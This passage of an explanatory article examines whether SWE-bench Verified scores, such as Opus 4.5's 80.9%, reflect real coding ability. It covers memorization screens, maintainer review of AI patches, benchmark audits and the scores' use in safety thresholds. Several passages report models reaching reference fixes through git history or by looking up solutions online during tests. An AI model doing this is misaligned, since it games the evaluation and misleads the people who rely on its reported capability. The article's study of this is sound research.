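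This design avoids the problem of comparing easy tasks with hard ones, but the disguise keeps a model from using its knowledge of Django's layout as well as its memory of the answers. That knowledge is a legitimate skill that also helps on new Django bugs. The new names can be confusing, too. The program might rename Django's `QuerySet`, which represents a database query, to `LedgerSuite`, and that would slow down a human programmer as well.

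Chen and colleagues tried to rule this out with 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. That is encouraging, but a fall in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which is hard to distinguish from luck. The team tested no Claude model, and its GPT-5.1 scored far below the 69.8% that Vals AI recorded for GPT-5.1 in a scaffold of the same name. The drop of 6 to 14 points is therefore a poor guide to how much Opus 4.5 would lose.

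Song tested for memory by repeating tasks, on the premise that a model's patches should vary between runs if it reasons but not if it recalls the fix. Song gave Opus 4.6 nine tasks, five times each. On three of them, it immediately produced nearly identical patches without any analysis. Two of the three were the Django tasks from OpenAI's examples, and its patches for both passed the tests in all five further runs.

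Identical patches don't prove recall, however, because a model will also repeat a short fix that is obvious. One of the Django fixes adds two lines, and the other replaces `$` with `\Z` in two places. Opus 4.6 had clearly learned these Django files well, since its patches fitted code it hadn't been shown. But nine tasks, some of them picked because other models had recited them, can't establish a contamination rate for all 500.

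### Anthropic's screen and an objection to it

In April 2026, Anthropic examined whether memorization explained Mythos Preview's score of 93.9%. A Claude model compared every submitted patch with the human-written one and estimated, from 0 to 1, how likely it was that the patch came from memory. Anthropic told it to look for signs such as copied comments and to disregard similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also flagged copied comments. If either method flagged any attempt by any model, Anthropic dropped the task for all models and recalculated the scores. It repeated this with probability cutoffs across the whole range.

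Mythos Preview stayed well ahead of Opus 4.6 at every cutoff. A cutoff of 0.7 removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench variants and narrowed its lead by at most 3.5 points. Its lead on the full SWE-bench Verified is 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 remained. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement, although it had seen signs of memorization in all three variants. In one case, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then reproduced the exact helper functions of the human patch.

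The objection is that a lead can survive this screen even if the new model gained every additional task through memorization. A GitHub user, kmdupr33, simulated such a case in *anthropic-error*. The simulation gives each of 500 imaginary tasks a random memorization score between 0.05 and 0.9. The older model solves 80% of them. The newer one solves the same tasks plus half of the rest, and the memorization score of each task it gains rises by 0.1 to 0.65, capped at 0.9.

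If Anthropic's rule is applied to these numbers with a cutoff of 0.7, the expected results are as follows.

| | All 500 tasks | The 360 tasks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80.0% | 84.9% |
| Newer model | 90.0% | 89.4% |
| Lead | 10.0 points | 4.5 points |

The newer model keeps a lead in the simulation, so the objection is right that a lead that survives filtering doesn't rule out memorization. The simulation also reproduces a pattern in Anthropic's data, where the newer model's success rate stays level and the older model's falls as the filter loosens and suspect tasks return. Anthropic acknowledges that this pattern is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder tasks.

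But the lead falls by more than half in the simulation, while Anthropic's real lead shrank by about a quarter at most. Even a looser cutoff of 0.8, which removes 16% of the imaginary tasks and is closer to what Anthropic removed, cuts the simulated lead to 5.3 points. Mythos Preview solved about 65 more tasks than Opus 4.6, and it was still ahead by at least 40 after the screen. Memory could explain the whole lead only if the screen missed most of the memorized fixes.

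That could happen to some extent, because a model can reproduce the idea of a memorized fix in different wording, and Anthropic has not published how often its screen misses such cases. So the lead's survival does not settle the matter, but the objection does not refute the more modest claim that memorization is unlikely to explain most of the lead. The screen is weaker evidence about the 80.9%, because Anthropic did not include Opus 4.5 in the comparison. Opus 4.6, which has a nearly identical score, did slightly worse on the suspect tasks than on the others, so there is no sign that those tasks raised its score.

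Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the release announcement from the same month, similarly reports in a footnote that the screens flagged some SWE-bench tasks and that Opus 4.7's improvement over Opus 4.6 holds when those tasks are excluded. It gives no figures, so readers can't check how much the lead narrowed.

Evidence from another benchmark suggests that memorization is still a concern with newer models. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has models rebuild public software projects from a specification, and measures what share of the 12-token sequences in their code also appears in the original. The highest share was 98% for both Fable 5 and Opus 5. More than half of the sequences matched in 30 cases for Fable 5 and 25 for Opus 5, but in only two for the smaller Sonnet 5. Fable 5 and Opus 5 are also among the top scorers on SWE-bench Verified.

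### Finding the fix during the test

A model that hasn't memorized the answer may still be able to look it up. Programmers track changes to a project with a tool called Git, and a copy of the project usually includes its history. If the copy for a task includes changes made after the issue was reported, a model with a command line can list them and read the human fix. Song cites a report to SWE-bench's maintainers that models could reach reference patches this way. A model with internet access could also open the pull request on GitHub.

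Epoch AI closes both routes in its own tests by deleting all project history after the original issue and blocking network access. Anthropic may well have taken the same precautions with Opus 4.5, but its account of the SWE-bench runs mentions neither. These precautions don't affect what a model learned in training. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of the harder benchmark, acknowledges that its own locked-down test procedure has this limit.

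## What a passed test says about software work

If all 500 tasks were sound and no model had seen any of them, a score of 80.9% would mean that Opus 4.5 can usually change the code so that the project's tests pass. How useful that is depends on how closely the tasks resemble ordinary programming work and whether a patch that passes is good enough to use.

### Small fixes in a few old projects

Most of the tasks are small repairs. Brand and Denain cite an analysis in which Amazon classified 87% of them as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactorings, which reorganize code without changing what it does. The human fix changes an average of 5 lines in tasks under 15 minutes, 14 in tasks of 15 minutes to an hour, and 50 in tasks of one to four hours. Across these tasks, the average is about 13.5 lines, compared with 33 in the original SWE-bench.

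The way the tasks were chosen explains much of this. Merged pull requests that changed the tests tend to fix small, isolated bugs. OpenAI's reviewers then removed the vague issues, which made the test fairer but left out working out what somebody wants, a common part of the job.

The projects are also few and well known. Django supplies nearly half the tasks, the five largest projects supply over 80%, and the five smallest about 8%. All the tasks are in Python. Half the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and a few concern the move from Python 2 to Python 3. A company's private code in another language would be much less familiar to a model.

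Some issues even suggest a fix. Other researchers call this "solution leak", but Brand and Denain disagree, because real bug reports often include suggestions and many projects ask for them. That seems right, since a suggested fix makes a task easier without making it unrealistic.

In June 2025, Brand and Denain wrote that saturation of the benchmark would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own. But they warned that the grading program runs only the test files that the human programmer changed, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass.

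### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

METR asked four people who maintain the projects to review AI patches. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, which runs tests. They reviewed 296 patches, covering 95 of the 500 tasks. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The main comparison uses the 265 patches that had passed the hidden tests.

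METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches and did not tell the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, as in a normal GitHub review. They could not run the tests, but they knew the patches had passed an automated grader. METR also told them not to object if a patch came without new tests, which made it easier for the models' patches to pass review.

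The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had already merged all of them. Reviewers evidently differ, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. The models' average score was 34.9 points lower by the maintainers' judgment than by the tests before this adjustment, and 24.2 points lower after it.

These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 21%. The maintainers therefore accepted roughly 37% of the passing AI patches, or 55% after the adjustment. METR says roughly half would not be merged. The adjustment is uncertain because 47 patches are a small sample. The 95% interval around the 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted acceptance rate could be anywhere from 46% to 68%.

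Some rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which a programmer could often fix quickly after a reviewer's comment. In more serious cases, the patch broke other code or did not solve the problem in the issue even though it passed the tests. When METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points.

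The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where the result depends on one person's standards. The models had a single attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the patch. METR does not claim that the models can't pass a review, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

The study did not include Opus 4.5. If the average acceptance rate applied to it, its 80.9% score would fall to about 45%. That estimate may be too low, because METR found that Sonnet 4.5, released two months before Opus 4.5, improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

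### Evidence of a real advance

A difference of a few points on a benchmark can be hard to notice in daily work. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) describes a weekend with a preview of the model. Opus 4.5 did most of the work on a new version of sqlite-utils, Willison's database tool, and changed 39 files in two days. When the preview expired on Sunday evening with some issues still open, Willison went back to Sonnet 4.5 and "kept on working at the same pace".

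That is what we'd expect from the scores. Opus 4.5 led Sonnet 4.5 by 3.7 points, so on 20 similar issues it should solve, on average, less than one more. Willison concluded only that this kind of work couldn't show a difference between the models, not that they were equally good.

Six months later, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026) called November 2025 an inflection point, when coding agents went "from often-work to mostly-work" and programmers could use them every day without spending most of their time on corrections. The two accounts are compatible, since the later one covers several models and the programs around them, and Willison says the change took a while to become clear.

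Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 scored 76.2% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. That is only 4.7 points below its score on SWE-bench Verified, where all the tasks are in Python, so the model's ability isn't confined to that language.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests models on command-line tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 59.3%, against 58.1% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 54.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 50.0% for Sonnet 4.5. The lead over Codex-Max means little, because Opus 4.5's score has a standard error of 1.3 points, the two models ran in different scaffolds, and Opus 4.5 had a thinking budget of 128,000 tokens. With the 64,000 tokens Anthropic used for most of its other tests, it scored 57.8% and came second to Codex-Max. The lead over Gemini 3 Pro also shrinks, because Gemini scored 56.7% on Anthropic's own, more reliable servers, according to a footnote in Anthropic's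 announcement. The gain over Sonnet 4.5 is more certain, at almost eight points even with the smaller budget.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. METR estimates those human times for a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then fits a curve to the model's results to find the horizon. On METR's original 170 tasks, the horizon was 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, 173 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 122 for Sonnet 4.5. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks and raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 to 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729.

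These numbers are rough. When METR ran the original tasks with different evaluation software, it measured 270 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 164 for Sonnet 4.5, which cut the lead from 137% to 65%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records a March 2026 correction that affected its measurements. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) warns against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Opus 4.5's lead over Sonnet 4.5 is much larger than that in both runs.

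A time horizon of five hours doesn't mean that the model can replace a programmer for an afternoon, because the tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and the human times come from people new to the project. The horizon also depends on the required success rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, it falls to 27 minutes if the model has to succeed 80% of the time, about the same as for older models. The model improved mostly at finishing some long tasks, and much less at finishing short ones reliably.

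Anthropic also gave the model the two-hour take-home exam it sets for performance engineers, who make programs run faster. Candidates speed up a program on a simulated chip and are scored on how few clock cycles the program needs. Anthropic announced that Opus 4.5 had a better score than any human candidate ever. According to a footnote, this result used parallel test-time compute.

*Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, by the exam's designer, Hume, gives a fuller account. In an ordinary session, Opus 4.5 passed the hiring threshold in under an hour, then stopped because it was convinced it could not improve further. Hume told it what cycle count was possible, and it found the trick it had missed. After two hours it had reached about 1,790 cycles, matching the best two-hour human result, which came from a candidate who had used Claude 4 heavily. With parallel test-time compute,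 it reached 1,579 cycles in two hours and 1,487 in eleven and a half. The best human solution without a time limit was still substantially faster than anything Claude had achieved.

Hume gave the model a hint, so its unaided, single-attempt result is a little weaker than a tie with the best candidate. It is still impressive, because the exam rewards a long series of improvements to one program, which is quite different from a 14-line bug fix, and Anthropic had not yet released the exam publicly.

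### SWE-bench Pro and its audit

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of 1,865 longer tasks that the data company Scale AI built from public and private projects. Opus 4.5 had scored 52.0% on it, almost 29 points lower than on Verified. That left plenty of room for improvement, but the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

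In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of those public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents and engineers then checked these tasks separately. The agents examined each task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and judged 200 tasks broken. Five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinions from the issue, the tests and the human patch before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks.

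OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. The reviewers looked for the narrow and wide tests already seen in Verified, as well as descriptions that mislead the model and tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. Neither group checked the 445 tasks the filter had let through, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed.

As with Verified, the best score is high enough to show that some of the unfair tasks can be passed. Weak tests were the main fault in about 30 of the agents' 200 tasks and 69 of the engineers' 249. The remaining tasks, about 170 and 180 respectively, should fail correct answers, which would limit the score to about 75–77%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 26 of those tasks by the agents' count and 36 by the engineers'.

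OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and traced the faults in both benchmarks to the pull requests they were built from. Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, and they often settle the details in a long discussion. They don't design those tests to judge every other possible solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks from scratch.

### Newer designs

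FrontierCode, released by the AI company Cognition in June 2026, follows this approach. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by more than 20 open-source maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each. The maintainers also set "blocker" criteria that a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch that fails any of these scores zero. Otherwise it earns points for qualities such as readable code.

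Several of the checks address weaknesses of SWE-bench Verified. In one, a language model can adapt the tests to fit the patch, for example by changing a function name. In pylint-4551, this could allow a correct fix to pass even if its author didn't know to use the name `get_annotation`. Another check runs the tested model's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, since a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug. A third limits which files the tested model may change and by how much. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data.

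At release, the best model was Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. It scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The difference reflects more than code quality, because the tasks are harder and one failed blocker reduces the whole score to zero.

The blockers can also be strict. In one task, the model had to send all warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but the patch failed because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. A maintainer has good reason to object, though in a real project one review comment would probably be enough to get it fixed.

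Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-bench Pro, but they measured this themselves, and outsiders can't check it because the tasks are private. Private code also doesn't prevent every kind of cheating. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the next version gives a score of zero to runs in which the model looked up a solution online. Cognition has since moved its leaderboard to version 2.0.

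Other new tests use much longer tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a set of 34 tasks from September 2026 that allows up to 20 hours for each. One task is to rewrite Git in another programming language. Each task gets a score from 0 to 100%, so partial progress counts. With only 34 tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks could be as high as 8.6 points, about five times the figure for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified.

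Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that a new benchmark is not enough, because the next one tends to develop the same problems. Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every score would come with an account of how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what precautions the developers took against leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, they would get a separate score. The rule would also cover companies' internal benchmarks, such as the "Expert-SWE" test on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without describing the tasks.

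For Opus 4.5, the most useful missing information is the list of the 82 tasks that OpenAI found defective. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings but not the labels for each task. With those labels and the model's result on each task, anyone could calculate its score on the other 418. Publishing hidden requirements could let future models train on them, but that matters little for a benchmark that OpenAI has already given up.

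### Scores in safety decisions

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified as part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to track dangerous abilities in its models. In 2024, OpenAI treated a model's ability to complete software tasks on its own as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. A model that can do such work unsupervised might also speed up AI research or act in ways its developer can't easily monitor. In its July audit, OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can distort the case for a model's safety.

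A developer may take unnecessary precautions if memorized answers make a model look more capable than it is, or skip necessary ones if unfair tests make it look less capable.

Anthropic used the 45 tasks that should take a person more than an hour as one of its autonomy tests. It treated an average pass rate above 50% over ten trials as a sign that a model could do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the 45, or 46.7%, just below that threshold.

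A few defective tasks could change that result. If four of the 45 were impossible, Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the remaining 41, or 51%. Anthropic described the 45 tasks as valid, but it did so three months before OpenAI's audit. At the audit's overall rate of 16.4%, about seven of them would be defective.

Crossing the 50% threshold would probably not have changed how Anthropic released the model, because the company already applied ASL-3, the security standard it aims to have in place by that point. The next threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company assessed this with its own research tasks and a survey of 18 employees, none of whom thought Opus 4.5 could do it. The model had roughly reached the limits Anthropic had set for its automated tests, and the company expected to rely more on expert judgment. By September 2026, Opus 5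 had solved about 41 of the 45 hard tasks in Vals AI's run, far above the 50% threshold.
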